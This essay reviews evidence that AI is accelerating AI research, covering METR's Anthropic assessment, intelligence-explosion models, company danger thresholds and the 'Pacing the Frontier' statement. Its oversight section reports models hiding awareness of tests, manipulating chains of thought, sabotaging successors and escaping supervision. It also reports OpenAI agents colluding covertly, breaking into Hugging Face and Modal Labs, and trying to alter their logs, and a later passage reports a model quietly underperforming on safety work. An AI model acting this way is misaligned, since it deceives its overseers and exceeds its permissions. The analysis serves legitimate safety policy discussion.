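If compute were already a hard limit, even very fast engineering would barely change the pace of AI progress. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment, which Anthropic redacted heavily.

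In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the substitution model to work out how much faster researchers must have become. She did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiment compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, research effort grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
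3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To allow for this, Cotra raises her estimate to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports have been far too high before.

Cotra assumed an elasticity of 1, but her reasoning can also be used in reverse to test the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. Algorithms could not then improve three times as fast, and they could improve twice as fast only if agents did all the work instantly. So if METR's central estimate is right, labour either substitutes for compute better than Amdahl's law allows or has more than half the weight. The low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, would fit an elasticity of 0.5. METR's evidence has several plausible readings, so this argument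 gives reason to doubt that compute is a hard limit today but does not disprove it.

### The share of progress due to engineers

These estimates suggest that all research labour accounts for roughly 7 to 30 per cent of past progress, a range found by multiplying two others. Better algorithms account for 21 to 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Within algorithmic research, labour's weight is somewhere between a third, based on the salary figures, and a half, which Cotra assumes. That weight can roughly stand for labour's share of the credit because labour and computing power have grown at fairly similar rates. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

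No one has a sound basis for saying how much of labour's contribution comes from engineering. Salary data don't separate hours spent fixing data loaders from hours spent deciding what to test. Even the range for all labour holds only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is close to 1 and algorithmic gains don't depend on scale. If labour and compute can't replace each other at all, there is no meaningful way to divide progress between them.

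Even if labour accounts for only a small share of past progress, automating it could still have a large effect, because companies could only hire people so fast. If labour has a weight of one-third and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, ten times as much labour would make research 2.2 times as fast with no extra experiment compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase would make it only 1.4 times as fast.

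## Whether AI-assisted research can keep accelerating itself

A laboratory whose agents doubled the speed of its research would soon have better agents, which might speed up its research again. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted in Cunningham and colleagues).

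I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out the possibility that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, even as the machines become better designers. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each new machine does research 10 per cent faster than its predecessor. If each improvement takes 5 per cent more work than the one before, progress speeds up, and the eleventh takes about seven and a half months. If each takes 20 per cent more work, progress slows down even though the machines keep getting better, and the eleventh takes 2.4 years.

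Cunningham and colleagues note that in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, a steady pace of progress has required more and more research effort. Whether AI is different depends on how much of that extra effort AI itself can supply.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways. The direct effect can help or hurt, because past discoveries provide tools for new ones but also use up the easy ones. The indirect effect is that better algorithms make AI models more capable, so the models do more of the research.

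The strength of each effect is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

(effect of existing algorithms on new ones) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Here "new ones" means the amount of improvement researchers find in a year. The threshold is 1 because efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate if the yearly improvement doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles. If the yearly improvement less than doubles, the percentage rate falls.

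Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.8. If the effect of capability on research is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Each time efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement grows only 1.74-fold (2 to the power 0.8), so progress fades. If the effect of capability on research is 0.9, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12. The yearly improvement then grows 2.17-fold with each doubling, and progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes eight months, later ones take this long:

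| Total strength | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (AI does no research) | 12.1 months | 43 years |
| 0.8 | 9.2 months | 32 months |
| 1.12 | 7.4 months | 3.5 months |

Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can therefore make an enormous difference. The table also assumes that the laboratory never hires anyone or buys more chips. Real laboratories do both, so they could keep up a fast pace with a total of 0.8.

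In the last row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the model predicts infinite progress after about eight years. Since that can't happen, the strengths must eventually fall.

### Fifteen per cent per point

To compare the condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it into three quantities whose product must exceed 1:

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
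2. The effect of algorithms on capability comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Models trained with twice the compute score about 4.5 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.
3. Nobody has measured the effect of capability on research, so they worked out how large it would have to be.

Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15 per cent better algorithms, and keeping up the pace afterwards takes roughly 15 per cent more research effort. For AI-assisted research to keep accelerating itself, the better model has to supply that extra effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

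The actual productivity gain seems to have been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, the feedback loop would have about 60 per cent of the strength it needs to keep accelerating.

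This figure could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold estimate is the staff's own, refers to a different model (Claude Mythos Preview), and is probably too high. It also measures only people's output, but research depends on compute too. If labour has half the weight, four times the labour only doubles research effort, which comes to 4.4 per cent per point.

On the other hand, the recent gain per point could be higher than the average. Suppose AI had made people 1.4 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all sixteen. The gain would be 3 per cent per point over the first ten and 19 per cent per point over the last six, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

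The threshold is uncertain as well. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency include 2.5-fold and tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, the threshold is about 18 per cent with 2.5-fold growth and 7 per cent with tenfold growth. The observed 9 per cent lies between them. So the calculation is useful mainly for showing what companies would have to measure, and is only weak evidence that the loop falls short of the threshold today.

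### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

Even if the condition were met, the acceleration might be narrow. The feedback loop needs only the skills that help AI find better algorithms, and many of those involve work that a computer can check. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and optimisation while improving slowly at work with no quick test of success. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all skills. The acceleration could still spread to other skills, for instance if a narrow system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

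The acceleration might also end once the work AI can't speed up becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve the algorithms for only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Amdahl's law describes the same effect for a researcher's time. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

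There is some direct evidence that agents run out of easy improvements. METR had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the results, estimate that human work on this problem costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after spending a few thousand dollars. The result comes from one run on one problem, and a better model might get further before levelling off.

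### If AI did all the research

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration describes a period when people still did much of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* considers what would happen if AI did all of it. Its authors are Alan Chan, Tom Davidson and 20 others, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less.

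If AI could match top researchers, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and agents in METR's RE-Bench tests used about 500,000 tokens on a job of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that AI this capable would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers.

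Better software would then enlarge this workforce, because the same chips could run more copies, or more capable ones. Chan, Davidson and their co-authors assume that doubling the quality of the software doubles the effective number of researchers. They take the other strengths from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of past progress in three areas of AI research. In the condition above, the direct effect is −0.01 and the loop through AI adds 1.40, for a total of 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

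The figure of 1.40 is hard to believe because it implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, even though researchers often duplicate one another's work. Compute also grew quickly during the years studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers probably came from more chips, a problem the authors acknowledge. If the figure were 1 and the direct effect stayed the same, the total would be 0.99, and progress would no longer accelerate. The estimates are also imprecise, and in two of the three areas the 90 per cent range includes values too low for acceleration.

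Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolding. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, but even many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one.

The two papers differ less than their conclusions suggest. Combining Ho and Whitfill's estimates with Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent gives a loop with about 0.83 of the strength it needs to keep accelerating. Chan, Davidson and their co-authors agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached that threshold, but think newer systems are getting close. Their larger claim is about full automation, for which there is no direct evidence.

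Full automation would not remove every delay. Training runs can take three months or more. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a laboratory would make two and a half years' worth of today's progress during one three-month run, so the new model would be out of date by the time it was trained. Laboratories could partly avoid this by improving an existing model through post-training. Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Models can generate their own practice material for mathematics and programming, but in fields such as biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

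A second feedback loop runs through money and hardware. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. This loop is slower because factories and data centres take years to build, and local opposition can stop them. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects because of such opposition. But the hardware loop could make up for a weak software loop. In a theoretical model, Davidson, Basil Halperin and two colleagues found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

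### Anthropic's faster progress

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research at a company. Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

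The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

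METR guessed, without decisive evidence, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might soon change.

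AI progress has sped up this much before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A new training method might also explain some of Anthropic's recent gains. However, METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so the recent acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress might help settle the question, but the company removed them from the published assessment.

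After doubling once, the pace may also stay at the new level. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change in pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on the company's unreleased models.

Cotra explains that agents would have to become more and more useful just to maintain a doubled pace of research as the easy discoveries run out. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether the acceleration will compound.

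### Forecasts

METR asked a panel in August 2025 whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Scores on Epoch AI's index rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, so if Anthropic's scores are rising twice as fast as before, its effective compute is probably growing about twice as fast too. With about two years left, both forecasts now look low, although this evidence comes from one company's benchmark scores. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

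In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. METR's panel considered a different event. Even with such a system, progress could slow if each successor were harder to build than the last. Progress could also triple in speed while people still made the main decisions.

Benjamin Todd's extrapolation is more aggressive. In November he projected from Anthropic's records of how much research Claude leads that it would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But agents probably first took over the work that was easiest to check, so automating the rest could take much longer than the trend suggests.

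## Is automating AI research one of the first dangerous capabilities?

People who consider faster AI research dangerous mostly worry about what it would bring sooner and whether anyone could still supervise the research, since the speedup doesn't hurt anyone directly.

A dangerous capability is one that could lead to severe harm unless people take precautions, much as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its "critical capability levels". An AI system that can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers could do harm directly, while automated AI research would do so indirectly, by bringing such abilities sooner and weakening people's control over the systems that have them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks both kinds: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

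The case for treating automated AI research as one of the first serious dangers has four premises:

1. AI will be able to automate AI research early, before most other skilled work.
2. Automated research will shorten the time until every other dangerous capability arrives.
3. It will produce more work than people can check.
4. It can happen inside a company without outsiders noticing.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

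### Early arrival

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Davidson and their co-authors give several reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. The work happens on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's, and the first to automate it gains a large advantage. Extending recent trends, they tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will handle research projects that take people months.

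One objection is that programming is the easy part, and research judgement may take much longer. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Ege Erdil of the start-up Mechanize said that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own, and that automating AI research would be vastly harder. The first part of his statement was out of date within about a year. The second part may still be right, since METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

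But research can speed up without being fully automated. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, although people still choose the problems. The premise is therefore well supported if it means that AI substantially speeds up research, but much less certain if it means that AI does the research without people.

### Less time to prepare

Suppose that at today's pace AI will be able to design a new pathogen six years from now, and that building the factories and warning systems to deal with one takes five years. The defences would be ready a year early. Now suppose AI progress doubles in speed, so that the capability arrives in three years. AI helps with the defences too, but construction and clinical trials are hard to speed up, so the defences still take four years and are ready a year too late.

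This example assumes that defence takes longer to speed up than attack, which is more plausible in some fields than in others. As Chan, Davidson and their co-authors point out, a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. In computer security, however, AI can look for and repair flaws as fast as it can exploit them. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes programmes that give defenders early access to new models, so that they can repair software before attackers get the same abilities.

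One objection is that attackers also have to work in the physical world. A better weapon design doesn't speed up laboratory experiments, and even AI that surpasses people at everything might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation take as long as before. That would delay new weapons as well as new medicines. But an attacker needs only one working weapon, while defenders have to protect everyone. So the premise is too strong if it covers every danger, but it holds for dangers where defence needs more physical work than attack.

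### More work than people can check

Lermen estimates how much people would have to read to supervise a large automated laboratory:

- Ten thousand agents that each produce 1,000 tokens per second generate about a trillion tokens a day.
- A thousand people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week.

The agents produce about 10,000 times as much text as the people can read. Real agents spend some time waiting for experiments, so 10,000 of them would produce less. But the total is realistic, since OpenAI already has enough computing power to generate about ten times as many tokens.

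Managers of large organisations check results and samples of work rather than reading everything their staff write. AI companies can do the same, and can also have other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour. Sampling finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If people read one action in 10,000, chosen at random, they have a 0.01 per cent chance of seeing any particular act of sabotage, so supervision would depend on the AI monitors.

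Those monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that this method is becoming less useful. GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its own chain of thought, and models can complete some long tasks without writing one. Tests of a model's behaviour have a similar weakness. Lermen cites an Anthropic study of Claude Mythos Preview in which measurements inside the model suggested that it recognised it was being tested in 29 per cent of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1 per cent.

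*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes what a model with harmful goals could do as a researcher. It could plant those goals in the training data for its successor, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour when grading other models. It could also use computers meant for experiments to work on escaping supervision.

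Nobody has shown that a model has done this to its successor. But in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately coordinated their work through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to alter the records of their actions. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and were trying to get a higher score. The agents weren't doing AI research, but the incident is good evidence that supervision can fail even at the present pace.

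### Progress behind closed doors

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so an acceleration would start where outsiders can't see it. Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Investors reward companies for showing what they have, and in Erdil's words, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, replied that a company might prefer to keep a model from its rivals once the model's main value lay in speeding up the company's own research.

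So far the companies have been fairly open. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research they delegate to AI, and Anthropic let METR study the acceleration of its research. But they choose what to reveal. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from the public, and Kahn mentions that OpenAI failed to disclose that its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Outsiders would probably notice a large acceleration eventually, but they might not learn of it in time or know what caused it.

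Secrecy would matter even if the models behaved perfectly. Fist and colleagues warn of a risk they call speculative, that a company with internal models far ahead of the public ones could gain great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion.

### The order so far

Anthropic and OpenAI judged that biology became a potential danger before automated AI research did. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

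Cyberattack came next. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a new model, and in September OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. By the definition OpenAI uses, a Critical model meets at least one of two conditions:

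- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattack, so the two companies' records are not fully comparable.

Among dangerous capabilities, automated AI research comes last in Anthropic's record. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below Anthropic's own engineers, and METR's tests were consistent with this. In the system card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about AI research. It also judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

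Automating AI research was not first if "first" means the first threshold a company judged a model to have reached. But these thresholds differ greatly in difficulty. A model reaches the lower biology threshold by significantly helping people with something like an undergraduate science degree. To reach the AI research threshold, it has to replace Anthropic's entire research staff or help double the pace of AI progress. A fairer comparison is the higher biology threshold, which requires a model to do the work of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Mythos 5.1 did not reach it either.

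Anthropic has also treated uncertainty differently in the two fields. In biology, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. For AI research, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that models had reached the threshold then in force, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but published a sabotage risk report as a precaution. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

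By August, Anthropic's confidence had fallen further. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment". So automated AI research is likely to be among the first few dangerous capabilities, but after at least two that do harm directly.

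### What counts as automating AI research

The answer also depends on how the capability is defined, and Anthropic has changed its definition several times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the changes, and a separate page of updates gives some of the earlier wording.

| Date | What Anthropic watched for |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI that can copy itself and survive on its own; no threshold for AI research |
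| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI that dramatically speeds up progress |
| February 2026 | Two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | A doubling that makes progress faster than before, not just faster than it would be without AI |

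Under the July wording, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI helped much. In this second case, automated research must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must point to still faster progress.

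Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace of progress means. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, two such years of progress happen in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold.

METR estimated in October that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, which is very close to this second condition. The threshold once seemed remote but is now within the estimate's margin of error. This doesn't show that Anthropic has reached it, because the estimate is uncertain and nobody knows whether progress will accelerate further.

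After the July change, AI systems could double the pace of AI progress, compared with what it would have been without them, and still not reach Anthropic's threshold. This could happen if easy discoveries ran out and progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI systems did enough of the research to restore it. Anthropic reasons that progress will remain steady if the two effects continue to cancel out. That makes sense if the main danger is speed. But people would still have handed over a great deal of research, and checking it would be just as serious a problem. Anthropic partly covers this with another threshold, for AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could plausibly sabotage the training of their successors.

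The policy no longer mentions the entry-level researcher. Anthropic replaced the earlier version two weeks after writing that it was struggling to rule the threshold out. The new wording better describes the feared acceleration, and Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Still, companies have an obvious temptation to move a threshold as they approach it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss.

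OpenAI sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Critical is therefore a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. High is much lower, and OpenAI's own records suggest its agents are somewhere near it. According to Kahn, more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in at least once, but one researcher can run several agents at the same time.

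Google DeepMind has changed how it classifies the danger of automating AI research. Its first framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) listed machine-learning research as one of four risk areas, alongside autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Clymer and colleagues quote a later description of the danger as people misusing models that can accelerate AI progress. By September 2025, the research thresholds were a separate group. One covered AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another AI that can do all the work of a Google research team at a similar cost. The *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 puts these thresholds in the same section as misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also added earlier warning levels, including one for a model's ability to act unnoticed and recognise its own situation.

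A threshold matters only if crossing it changes what a company does. For automated research, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development work, protect its models against the best-equipped attackers, and let outside experts review its safety case. But since February 2026 it has not promised to meet its full safety recommendations regardless of what competitors do. It commits to delaying its models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Otherwise it would only "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace.

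### Reasons for optimism

Some people expect AI to do most AI research but still think the result will be manageable. Experiments need computing power, which may keep the acceleration small. Fist and colleagues think even full automation might only continue the present trend. In August 2026, they noted that Epoch AI's benchmark results across the industry showed no recent speed-up. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is also lower when it includes models from other companies.

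A modest acceleration would leave time to respond. At twice the present pace, five years of progress would take two and a half, which is uncomfortably short but long enough to pass laws and correct mistakes. At ten times the present pace, it would take six months. AI may also surpass people at programming and mathematics long before it surpasses them at everything else, which would give governments more warning. These are good reasons not to assume a sudden explosion in progress, but they are weaker reasons to wait, because some precautions take years to prepare.

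The most ambitious hope is that AI will also automate safety research. Teams of Claude agents have done far better than two human researchers on one safety problem, although the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Lermen expects AI to help less with safety than with capabilities, because a program can score a model's mathematics but nobody has a reliable score for honesty or willingness to accept correction. Some safety questions are also conceptual, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it disagree.

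A company could compensate by shifting spending toward safety research. If agents make capability research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast, and progress is proportional to spending, the company has to double the ratio of safety to capability spending to keep the old balance. It could afford to do this, but competitors who don't will move ahead faster. The quality of the safety work matters too. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so.

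Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defensive systems. Kahn considers this circular, because the danger comes from powerful AI and the proposed defense is to build more of it. The argument can still hold in computer security if defenders receive each new model first and have time to use it. It is much weaker when applied to supervising the models themselves. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

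### The July 2026 statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,324. They included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz reproduces most of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

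They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and they disagree with each other about much else, as The Decoder explains. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying that acceleration may at some point become so great that the world has to pace it.

The statement's main argument is about competition. Two companies may both prefer to slow down together, but a company that slows alone loses customers and influence to the other, and one that races while the other slows can gain. Each therefore has a reason to race whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had agreed to slow down. Axios describes the laboratories' position as this "prisoner's dilemma". An agreement could solve it, but only if each side can check that the other is keeping to it, and countries have the same problem. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly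 (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further than the employees. They called on the laboratories to pace development together, and considered this probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assessed the statement claim by claim:

- **Companies are close to fully automating AI research.** This has some support, though the evidence is stronger for engineering than for judgement.
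- **Automating it would pose serious risks.** The risks are plausible but hard to measure.
- **The option to pace is a good response.** This depends on what "pacing" means, which the statement leaves vague.

They suggest a more precise meaning. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed those thresholds, the government would encourage them to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or making models and society safer. AI could still progress much faster than it does today.

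This version is easier to defend than a general slowdown because it keeps many of the benefits of AI. But it would need careful rules about where the resources go. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, researchers moved nearly all the freed GPUs to other models within a week. A rule that limited one kind of research without directing the computing power elsewhere might move the risk instead of reducing it.

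Most of the institute's 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful even if research never accelerates. For example, it recommends a programme to develop ways of verifying what happens inside data centres, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's centre for testing AI. These are sensible first steps, because enforcing an agreement on pacing requires a way to check compliance and staff who understand the research.

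### Minimum safeguards and compulsory disclosure

After a 2025 workshop of 20 experts from several countries, Clymer and colleagues proposed more specific safeguards that AI companies should have in place by the time they reach each of two thresholds. Their group included researchers from China, the United States and Canada.

A company reaches the lower threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its researchers and software engineers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, even if agents do the work. The company should also be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power for unauthorised purposes. OpenAI may be close to this point, since the median respondent to its survey would give up 40 per cent of a team's headcount rather than lose the best coding agents.

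The higher threshold is for AI agents that could improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before agents reach this threshold, companies should be ready to tell their governments quickly about any new catastrophic risk, and able to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing the software.

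These safeguards sound modest but are hard to implement. If agents produce research thousands of times faster than anyone can read it, people can understand it thoroughly only by relying on summaries from other AI systems. Clymer and colleagues would allow this only with strong evidence that those systems are trustworthy. The time to prepare is also short. They expected most safety practices to take more than two years to prepare, and projected that agents might do a week's software engineering by early 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September 2026.

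Existing laws do little to reveal whether companies are prepared. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models they use internally, but Fist and colleagues found that neither requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Several bills in Congress would go further:

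- The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate AI research.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers or violations of the law.

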